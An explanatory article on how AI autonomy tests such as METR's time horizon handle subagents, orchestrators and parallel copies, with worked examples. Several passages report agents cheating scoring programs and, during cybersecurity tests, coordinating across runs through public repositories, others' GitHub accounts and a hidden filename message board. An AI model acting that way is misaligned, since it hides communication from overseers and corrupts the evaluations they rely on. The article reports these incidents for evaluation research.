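# Subagents, parallel copies and orchestration in tests of an AI model's autonomy

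## What does an autonomy test measure, and where do copies and subagents come in?

An autonomy test measures how much work an artificial intelligence (AI) model can finish without human help. The tester gives the model a task and some tools, such as a command line and a place to save files, lets it work until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance, and then scores the result. Most of the tasks come from software work, where a program can score the result by running checks on the code. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, contrast these tests with older benchmarks, which mostly measure static knowledge. A model can know a lot about programming and still fail to finish a program. When Kwa, West and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model, they found that it had given up too early in half of them.

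In one of their tasks, the model receives example files that show the same records in two formats, and it has to write a short Python program that converts the first format into the second. It isn't given the conversion rules, so it has to work them out from the examples. People with the right skills needed 56 minutes. To explain most of the vocabulary with this task, suppose that the records are a shop's orders and that the shop is moving to a new system.

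### The parts of an agent

Strictly speaking, a *model* is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. The file does nothing until someone runs it, and each running copy is an *instance*. Any number of instances can run from the same weights at once, just as any number of people can use the same spreadsheet program to work on different sheets.

An instance's *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time. On the shop's job, the window fills up with the instructions, then the example files, then each draft of the program and each error message. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, an Anthropic guide to its coding product, explains that in long sessions every file read and every abandoned tangent stays in the window, slowing responses and raising the cost. Developers count that cost in tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word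 or part of one, that a model reads and writes.

An instance on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around it that turns the text into action. The scaffold puts the shop's instructions into the window, and the instance replies with a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the window. The instance then requests a file, and later it drafts the program, has the scaffold run it, reads the error and tries again. The loop continues until the instance submits something. An *agent* is an instance working inside such a loop towards a goal.

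Some scaffolds also include a tool that starts another instance. The agent writes a brief, and the scaffold opens a new instance with that brief and little or none of the conversation so far. The new instance, called a *subagent*, works by itself and sends back only its result. The agent that divides the job and combines the results is the *orchestrator*. For the shop, the orchestrator might have one subagent work out from the example files how dates and prices convert, and have another check the finished program. Starting fresh helps the checker because it has none of the assumptions that went into the program.

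Speed may not be the main benefit of subagents. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), a principal engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that a subagent's value lies in what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. Garg based the argument on a single incident and calls the work exploratory, but it agrees with Anthropic's advice to delegate when a side job means reading dozens of files. In the same guide, Anthropic advises against delegating when the job is small, when two agents would edit the same file, or when each step needs the full output of the last. By these criteria, the shop's program, which one person can write in an hour, is a borderline case.

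Subagents can differ from the agent that started them. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each has its own instructions, tools and permissions, so one may be limited to reading files while another can change them. A user can also run a subagent on a different, cheaper model, so a task attributed to one model may include the work of two.

Subagents of this kind report back to the orchestrator and cannot talk to one another. Anthropic offers "agent teams" for work in which the agents have to coordinate. A *multi-agent system* is any arrangement in which several agents work on one task, including both of these.

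The last term is the *token budget*, the total amount of text that all the instances in a run may read and write. If a subagent reads forty order files, they stay out of the orchestrator's context window but still count towards the budget. Anthropic likewise counts a subagent's requests towards the same usage limits as the main conversation.

### How testers compute a time horizon

The most widely cited autonomy score is the *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The share of tasks completed would mean little to anyone who did not know the tasks, so the time horizon expresses the result as human working time.

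METR first contracts professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the ordinary average is 70 minutes and the geometric mean is 60. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

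Next, the agent attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it has kept its method and results, describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and if a task is graded on a scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Staff then look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and check whether the token budget was large enough for the model to show what it could do.

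The third step fits a curve. Longer tasks are harder on the whole, so success falls as human time rises, and Kwa and colleagues describe the fall with a logistic function:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Fitting the curve to the agent's record gives h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so the final step is to read off h as the 50% time horizon.

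A hypothetical agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as one step. The formula gives it a 51% chance of success on the shop's 56-minute job, 86% on a job of seven and a half minutes (three halvings below the horizon), and 14% on an eight-hour job (three doublings above). Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, is only about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, a model from the early part of the record, a 50% horizon of four minutes, about the time a person takes to look up a fact online.

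A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that an agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for competent people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

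The time horizon measure has errors of its own. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that METR leaves failed human attempts out of the timing and treats the resulting average as exact. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly changes the estimated pace of growth. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks get scarcely harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Neither criticism does much to weaken the claim that horizons have grown quickly, but both matter more to anyone who wants to write a particular number of hours into a rule.

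Long tasks cause further problems, because few people are willing to do many of them and a suite soon runs out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026 METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on the suite it was then using. By November it had newer and harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

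METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people or many instances of a model. Its typical long task is more like tracking down faults in a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next problem and the worker has to remember what has already failed. The time horizon therefore measures work that does not split into independent pieces. The number of copies could matter as much as the time horizon of each copy for the large share of paid work that does.

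### One set of weights, three set-ups

Laws that limit AI autonomy might need a test of this kind, because they have to define where autonomy begins. Some proposals would confine AI to tools that act under a person's direction, and others would require a licence for systems that act on their own. To apply either rule, an official needs a procedure for classifying real products that different laboratories could repeat with much the same result, and the everyday meaning of "autonomous" doesn't provide one. AI companies face a similar problem with their own rules. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The dangers they have in mind include AI that could develop weapons of mass destruction by itself, or copy itself and adapt outside human control.

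Now suppose an official sends a testing laboratory the shop's job and one file of weights. The laboratory can run the test in at least three ways.

A single instance of the model can read the example files, write the program, run it, correct it and submit it. Everything the instance learns along the way has to fit in one context window.

A test can start with one instance that can call subagents. The instructions, files and scoring stay the same, but the agent has one more tool. Claude Code's built-in subagents are available by default in interactive sessions, and the model often starts them without a request from the user. To test a single instance, a tester has to block the tool that launches them, which takes one line in a settings file. METR lists Claude Code among the scaffolds for its own tests.

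Or the laboratory can start a hundred instances, give each its own machine, and connect them through a shared forum. This setup doesn't need an orchestrator. One instance might post that the old system writes the day before the month, and the others can use the discovery or ignore it. At the end there may be a hundred candidate programs, so the group needs a way to choose which one to submit. If each instance can use as many tokens as the lone agent had, the group has a hundred times the token budget.

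Companies already run systems like this last one. In Anthropic's research project *Automated Alignment Researchers*, staff gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum, common storage for code and a server that scored their ideas. They worded each copy's prompt a little differently so that the copies would not all pursue the same idea. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and an identical prompt, and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent made the final decisions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked through a shared database.

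In the time-horizon formula of Kwa and colleagues, h carries the label "agent", which they define as a model together with its scaffold. The laboratory could fit separate curves for the lone instance, the instance with subagents and the hundred instances on the forum, and the formula does not require the three values of h to agree. In ordinary speech, all three would still be "the model's" time horizon. A legislator who limits "the model's" autonomy to some number of hours has not said which value counts, and the official cannot find out by inspecting the weights, because the file is the same in all three cases.

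## How do evaluators treat subagents and parallel copies now?

Some of METR's time horizons measure a single instance working alone, and others measure several instances that confer before every action, but METR publishes both as the horizon of a named model. The difference depends on which scaffold METR used, and most of its measurements have used either ReAct or Triframe. METR explained how the two work in February 2026, when it compared them with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products.

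### METR's scaffolds, step by step

ReAct is the plain loop from the shop's example, with a single instance choosing every action.

Triframe adds subagents to every turn of the loop. An advisor suggests a strategy, then several actors working in parallel each propose a next action, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, and the next turn starts from its result.

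Suppose Triframe runs the shop's job with three actors and two raters. The advisor recommends settling the date format first. One actor proposes printing ten orders in both formats, another proposes writing the whole program at once, and the third proposes searching for documentation. The raters prefer the first proposal, so the scaffold prints the ten orders and drops the other two proposals. Six subagents contributed to that one command. If the job takes 40 commands, the run includes 240 such contributions, but METR still records it as one run of one model.

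A Triframe score for "one model" therefore reflects the combined work of several instances. The instances all consider the same next step instead of dividing the job, so any gain comes from choosing better actions, and the job moves forward one action at a time, as in ReAct.

Claude Code lets the model decide when to use subagents, so the number of instances can vary from run to run. The version of OpenAI's Codex that METR tested was closer to ReAct, with a more sophisticated file-editing tool. Anthropic and OpenAI tuned these scaffolds to their own models and wrote much more elaborate instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but hasn't tuned either of its scaffolds to one company's models.

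To choose a scaffold, METR tries a new model on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability before running the larger set that produces the score. It measured GPT-5 with Triframe and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, and preliminary tests of the opposite pairing suggested that each model did better with the scaffold it got. This is sensible *elicitation*, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. But it also means that comparing the two horizons compares a group of GPT-5 instances with one instance of Opus 4.5.

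The scaffold can determine whether a model has a score at all. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others partly because of the work of adapting the scaffold. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to how the scaffold calls tools.

### The comparison of February 2026

Some readers doubted METR's figures because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. If those scaffolds are better at software engineering, they should produce longer time horizons. METR had already run Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvement. In February it repeated the check on its new task suite with newer versions of both products.

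The METR researcher who ran the check took ready-made versions of Claude Code and Codex, added messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left, and made the software retry requests that timed out. When a company's scaffold did far worse than METR's on a task, the researcher read the transcripts to look for technical faults. In some runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored those runs. A language model scanned all the runs for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the ones it flagged.

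| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Token budget for each run | Company's scaffold ahead in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% of bootstrap samples |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% of bootstrap samples |

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on chance. The analyst repeatedly draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates both horizons each time. The bootstrap showed no clear advantage for either Claude Code or ReAct. Triframe had a longer horizon than Codex in about 85% of the samples, which suggests an advantage for Triframe but is not statistically significant.

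Each pair compares a single loop with a scaffold that can use several instances. Being able to start subagents made no visible difference for Opus 4.5. GPT-5 probably did somewhat better with the committee than alone, but Opus 4.5 seems to have done worse with the same committee. Extra instances did not reliably improve results on METR's tasks, and their effect seems to depend on the model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the subagents, because the scaffolds in each pair also differ in their instructions and tools. METR also doesn't report how often Opus 4.5 started a subagent.

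The token budgets could have distorted the result, since Claude Code and Codex may need more tokens than METR's scaffolds to do the same job. To check, the researcher plotted the horizon at each level of token use, counting runs still unfinished at that level as failures. If the curve flattens well before the limit, the agent had enough tokens. A sudden rise at the end suggests that it was running out and hurried to submit what it had. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not flatten enough to rule out a shortage, so the researcher ran the test again with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary horizon barely changed.

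The transcripts contain some more likely reasons for the weak results. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited the number of queries, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user. People mostly use both products interactively and check on the work, while METR's agents get no human input. The researcher expected that small changes, such as an instruction not to give up early, could improve the results moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might also use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

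### Why divisible work stays out of the time horizon

METR's choice of tasks may also explain why extra instances helped so little. METR looks for coherent units of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". Under this rule, the thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. METR also applies the rule to a search for needles in a ten-million-word haystack.

METR has a good reason for the rule. Without it, a tester could lengthen any time horizon by combining short tasks. For example, a person who needs a minute to add up an invoice would need about eight working years to add up a million of them. A spreadsheet can add up all of them, but nobody would conclude that it has an eight-year time horizon.

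The score therefore doesn't reflect how many copies are at work. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon receives a thousand one-hour problems. A single instance, solving them one after another, would get about half right. A thousand instances working in parallel would also get about half right, in roughly the time one instance needs for one problem. The horizon is one hour in both cases. METR doesn't report how long its agents take, because that varies with the company running the model and the exact set-up, so its other results wouldn't show the speed-up either.

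A lot of work lies between these extremes. Several programmers can divide a large program, but they have to agree on how the parts fit together and fix them when they don't. METR's rule excludes only work that splits trivially, so it allows tasks like this, and longer tasks probably offer more chances to divide the work. On such tasks, a scaffold that divides work well might increase the time horizon as well as the speed.

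METR's November update added longer, more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues focused the update on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

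Extra copies probably help less with work that takes a researcher's judgment to evaluate. When a program can check the answer, a hundred copies can each make an attempt and the group can submit whichever one passes. When the model lacks the judgment to recognise a good answer, adding copies may not supply it. Subagents might therefore lengthen a model's time horizon on METR's checkable tasks but do little for its open-ended work. A time horizon from the longer tasks would be easier to interpret if it were reported with the scaffold and token budget.

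### Who reports multi-agent results

METR also assesses some models before their release, relying less on the time horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 succeeded on some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without more hard tasks. METR's summary doesn't describe the scaffold or any rule on subagents. Both matter because a limit measured with a single instance may not hold for a group.

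Three months later, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR also drew on its background knowledge of earlier models and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. One was an open-ended research task that ended in a written report, and another was a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

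The training contest was also the main test behind METR's November judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. For its other evidence, METR (2026) relied largely on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit both summaries before METR approved them. In this kind of evidence, subagents may have been used on some benchmarks and not others, and the developer is often the one who knows which.

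Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. In the multi-agent section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares single agents with two kinds of group on two benchmarks. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way, without internet access or tools that recover the original code.

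One of the two designs is a team of five or ten agents. Each agent sees the whole task and has the same tools, including tools for messaging teammates and for waiting until a message arrives. A lead agent coordinates the others and submits the final answer if the task needs one. On ProgramBench, each agent works on its own copy of the code and shares changes with the rest.

In the other design, a lead agent starts subagents and keeps working while they run. Each subagent sees only the lead's instructions, not the original task. It can message the lead and the other subagents, and when it finishes, it stays idle until the lead gives it a new task. The lead can also check on subagents or delete them, and Anthropic set no cap on how many it may start.

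Every agent in these groups has a limit of one million tokens. On ProgramBench the single agent has the same limit, so a team of five can use up to five times as many tokens. On BrowseComp Anthropic also tested a single agent with ten million tokens, which matches the combined limit of the team of ten. Anthropic counts the tokens of all agents when it reports usage and cost. The groups generally reached a given score sooner than a single agent did, but at a higher cost.

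Anthropic also found a way to report speed without the variation that keeps METR from doing so. For each agent, it divides the number of tokens by fixed reference speeds for reading and writing, then adds the measured time the agent's tools took. The slowest agent's total counts as the group's time. Anthropic ran the tests on a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 without its safety classifiers, and cautions that the scores are for comparing the set-ups, not for judging the released model's performance.

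The card reports these results in its chapter on general capabilities, while the autonomy evaluations are in the chapter on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes there that its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but neither multi-agent benchmark tests research.

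In August 2026 Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or are inclined to do. The only two exceptions Anderson counted in system cards were Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, and the "basic" capability tests in the Opus 5 card.

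Anderson words the claim too strongly. Anthropic's tests cover two ways of organising a group and include single-agent baselines, with figures for cost and speed, which is more than the word "basic" suggests. METR's February comparison also tested scaffolds that can use several instances, and Triframe scores have always included groups of subagents, though they weren't labelled that way. Developers have measured larger groups in research outside their system cards, such as the 45 agents Anthropic used to look for security flaws. Anderson even reproduces an Anthropic graph that compares how many flaws a coordinated group and independent agents found using the same number of tokens.

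Anderson has a stronger case about release decisions. If the count of system cards is right, Opus 5 was the only model, as of August, whose system card included tests of what a cooperating group can do. The gap may matter more as models change. Developers now train agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator, and METR's comparison used two models from 2025, so its finding that extra instances add little could already be out of date.

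The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, the open-source framework on which METR runs its suite. METR's researcher needed only minor changes to run Claude Code and Codex in it. The institute also tested Opus 5 on simulated computer networks before the model's release. But the multi-agent finding that Anderson cites from the institute came from an incident during its cybersecurity testing of a different model, Mythos 5. Instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

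OpenAI had a similar problem during cybersecurity evaluations of its own models. Its agents turned filenames in an internal system into a hidden message board, and some used attack methods that others had posted there. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer requests. According to Anderson, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

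Contact between runs is a problem even when a tester only wants to measure one instance. METR's method treats the six runs on each task as independent attempts, but if a later run can read what an earlier one left behind, six successes may come from a single discovery.

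## Why can several copies finish a task that one copy cannot?

Several copies of a model can finish a task that one copy cannot because a single copy often fails for reasons other than a lack of skill. It may commit to an approach that doesn't work, fill its context window with text it no longer needs, or submit a mistake that a second look would have caught. Extra copies have the same weights, so they add no new skills, but they can help with all of these problems. They also use more tokens and introduce failures of their own.

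### Parallel search

The simplest way to use extra copies is to have each one attempt the whole task. The hypothetical agent with a one-hour time horizon had a 14% chance of finishing an eight-hour job. If five copies attempt the job and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. By this calculation the group has an eight-hour horizon, although no individual copy has improved.

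The calculation only works if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the copies fail for different reasons. METR's GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and more attempts do not help on tasks like those.

Copies can also divide a search instead of repeating it. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a research system in which a lead agent splits a question into parts, subagents investigate the parts at the same time, and the lead combines their findings. Anthropic considers thoroughness the main benefit. Its multi-agent systems often take longer than a single agent because they do much more work. By contrast, the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found that a group of agents reached a given score on broad web searches 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent. The two findings are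 compatible because Moonshot measured the time needed to reach a fixed score, while Anthropic's groups keep searching after a single agent would have stopped.

Searching in parallel loses much of its value if every agent adopts the first plausible answer that one of them finds. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) presents a research system designed to delay that agreement. Its subagents share a message board, but while isolated, a subagent can only write to it. The isolation is incomplete because each subagent's prompt still lists the other tasks and shows the latest tool input of those in progress.

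### A clean context for each part

Anthropic illustrates the second mechanism with a customer whose order isn't working. A single support agent that looks up the order has more than 2,000 tokens of purchase and shipping history in its context window while it diagnoses the fault. If a subagent does the lookup, the support agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Anthropic recommends using a subagent when a side task produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task.

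If this mechanism works by saving space, it should matter less as context windows grow. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation. Each job was a network of subtasks, some of which needed the results of others. A language model assigned the subtasks to agents and decided how much of each result to pass on. A program then calculated the quality of the outcome without running the agents. When an agent's window overflowed, the program compressed its contents and lowered the quality.

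| Context window of each agent (tokens) | Quality with one agent | Quality with several agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | 0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | 0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.007 |

With the largest context window, one agent did better than several on all but the biggest jobs, which had 100 subtasks. Some models have much larger windows than the simulation allowed. Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5 with a window of 256,000 tokens in February 2026, and its later model, presented that July in *Kimi K3* (2026), has a window of one million. A job that needed several agents in 2025 may now fit into one agent's window.

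The simulation probably understates how useful subagents still are, though. Its agents lose information only when their windows overflow, whereas Anthropic finds that the quality of a real model's answers can decline as the window fills. But developers can also have an agent summarise its own history, which reduces the need for subagents. Experiments are needed to show how much of the advantage remains for real agents on long jobs.

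### Specialised roles

Copies of one model can do different jobs if the scaffold gives them different instructions and tools. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, an orchestrator can call on a planner that breaks down the task, an explorer that can only read, and a coder that writes files and runs commands. For three independent monthly summaries, the recommended approach is to launch three coders at once, one for each summary.

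Narrow roles can make an agent more reliable. Anthropic finds that an agent with more than about 20 tools often struggles to choose the right one. In its example, one agent works with a company's sales, marketing and messaging software and has over 40 tools, many of them similar. Splitting the work among three specialized agents solves the problem, as long as the orchestrator sends each request to the right one.

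Dividing a job by profession tends to work badly. Anthropic tried splitting software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The tester didn't know why the implementer had made its choices, and each handoff lost more of the explanation. Anthropic advises developers to divide work according to the information each part needs. In the shop's case, one agent should write and test the date conversion, because both jobs depend on the same example files. If the shop had 60 branches, each with its own old order format, it could give each branch to a separate agent.

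### Checking by a second agent

A checker is the exception to that advice because it needs the result, the criteria and a way to run the tests, but very little information about how the work was done. In the simplest arrangement, which Anthropic calls generator-verifier, one agent produces a result and another checks it, sending it back with reasons until it passes or the loop reaches a limit.

Suppose an agent completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent then has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of finishing the task, or about 35%.

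Now add a checker that catches 80% of failed steps, and let the agent retry each step once when the checker rejects it. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be caught and succeed on the retry:

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972

Ten such steps all succeed with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 75%. The same weights previously succeeded one time in three, so a test that requires 50% success would now pass them instead of failing them. In this example, a checker that catches only 37% of failed steps is enough to raise the overall success rate to 50%.

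The calculation assumes that a retry has the same 90% chance of success as a first attempt, that the checker is equally likely to catch any failure, that it never rejects good work, and that success on one step doesn't affect the next. The first two assumptions are the most doubtful, because the checker and the worker usually share the same weights. If one of the shop's old orders is dated 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the agent reads it as 4 March, another copy may well make the same mistake, and so may the agent on its second attempt. If a retry succeeds only a quarter of the time, the total falls from 75% to 43%, back below the threshold.

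A check against something outside the model is safer. Running the program on the example files reveals the wrong date regardless of the checker's own judgment. Anthropic says the most significant problem with this pattern is that the checker runs only one or two tests and reports success when they pass. It recommends giving the checker specific criteria, explicitly telling it to run the whole test suite, and including inputs that should fail. It adds that more capable orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their subagents' work without a separate checker.

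### How copies coordinate, and what it costs

Agents that share a job also need a way to pass on their findings. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, because this pattern handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead. Every finding passes through the orchestrator, which gives it a coherent view of the job but can make it a bottleneck. If a subagent looking for security flaws finds something that affects another subagent's design review, the orchestrator has to detect the connection and pass on the finding. Important details often disappear after several handoffs.

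The scaffold determines how freely an orchestrator can delegate. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Pi that has no subagent tool in its core. An extension of about 1,000 lines adds one, which starts each subagent as a separate program. It can run up to four subagents at a time from a list of at most eight tasks, or run them in sequence and pass each one's output to the next. The orchestrator can't send a message to a subagent that is already working.

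In a standing team, the workers stay active and take one task after another from a shared queue. If ten workers handled the shop's 60 branches, each could learn the quirks of the formats it worked with, while a fresh subagent would have to learn them again. But the workers can't easily share unfinished findings. Two of them may change the same file in incompatible ways, and the coordinator has to cope with one worker finishing in two minutes while another takes twenty.

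Agents can also work without a coordinator by reading and writing a shared database or document, a pattern known as shared state. All the agents can see a discovery immediately, and the group can continue if one agent stops. OpenAI's agents improvised a version of this when they used filenames to post messages to each other. Without a coordinator, two agents may follow the same lead, or agents may keep responding to each other's notes without getting closer to an answer. Anthropic therefore recommends an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit or a number of rounds without new findings. Its remaining pattern, the message bus, sends each event to the agents subscribed to that type of event. It suits work that arrives unpredictably, such as security alerts, but if the router misdirects an alert, the mistake may go unnoticed.

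All of these patterns use extra tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because the agents read the same material more than once, write messages to each other and summarise their results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Anthropic's research system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

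In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of four designs and estimated how much each amplifies errors relative to a single agent.

| Design | Extra tokens compared with one agent | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents whose results are combined at the end | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents that exchange messages directly | 263% | 7.8 |
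| Agents under an orchestrator | 285% | 4.4 |
| An orchestrator plus direct messages | 515% | 5.1 |

Independent agents add little overhead because they never communicate, but this also means nobody corrects their mistakes. An orchestrator adds far more overhead but can stop an error before it reaches the final result. Error amplification harmed performance less than you would expect from the amplification figures. Independent agents succeeded on 37% of tasks on average, against 47% for a single agent, and once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other drawbacks of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

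Kim and colleagues also show how a group can waste effort on a task with nothing to divide. In a crafting game, a single agent made a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A group under an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

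### How many agents make a job faster?

A second invented example shows why more agents eventually slow a job down. Let one agent take one unit of time to do the whole job. A share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n agents divide the rest evenly, and each agent after the first adds a coordination cost c:

T(n) = s + (1 − s)/n + c(n − 1)

The speed-up is 1/T(n). It could never exceed 1/s, even with unlimited agents and no coordination overhead. With that overhead, the best number of agents is about √((1 − s)/c), the point where another agent would add as much time as it saves.

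Suppose that 20% of a job is sequential and that each extra agent adds 0.5% of the time one agent would take, so s = 0.2 and c = 0.005. The best team has about 13 agents and finishes 3.1 times faster than one agent. A team of 100 would be only 1.4 times faster than one agent, which is slower than a team of two. If 80% of the job is sequential, the best team has about six agents and is 1.2 times faster than one. A team of 40 then takes exactly as long as one agent, and a larger team takes longer.

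These results depend on which agents communicate with each other. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) applies an idea from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software projects that explains how adding people can slow a project down. If every agent may need to communicate with every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 13 agents have 78. If agents report only to a coordinator, the number of links grows in proportion to the team. When the same half percent is added for each link instead of each agent, the best team size in the first example falls from 13 to six, and its speed-up falls from 3.1 to 2.4.

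Wu and colleagues looked for a best team size in practice by having teams of one to 32 agents build web applications. Total token use kept rising with team size, while tokens per agent were lowest at around eight. This doesn't establish that eight is the best size, since tokens per agent can fall simply because each new agent has less to do, and the measure leaves out the quality of the finished application. Ren and colleagues did measure quality in a simulation, where raising the maximum team size from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number of agents used but barely changed the scores.

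Speed can lengthen a team's time horizon only when it helps the team finish before the tester's time limit. The formula also leaves out tokens. The 13-agent team finishes in a third of the time but would use more tokens than one agent, because each new agent has to read its instructions and report back. To find out whether those extra tokens would have helped a single agent just as much, testers need to compare the two using the same number of tokens.

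### Training a model to delegate

In many early multi-agent systems, people made the important decisions in advance. According to Epoch AI, the prompts for Anthropic's research system specified the agents' roles and how many agents to start for a task. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that models trained to start and coordinate their own copies would soon replace such hand-written rules, much as training had made it unnecessary to tell a model to think step by step.

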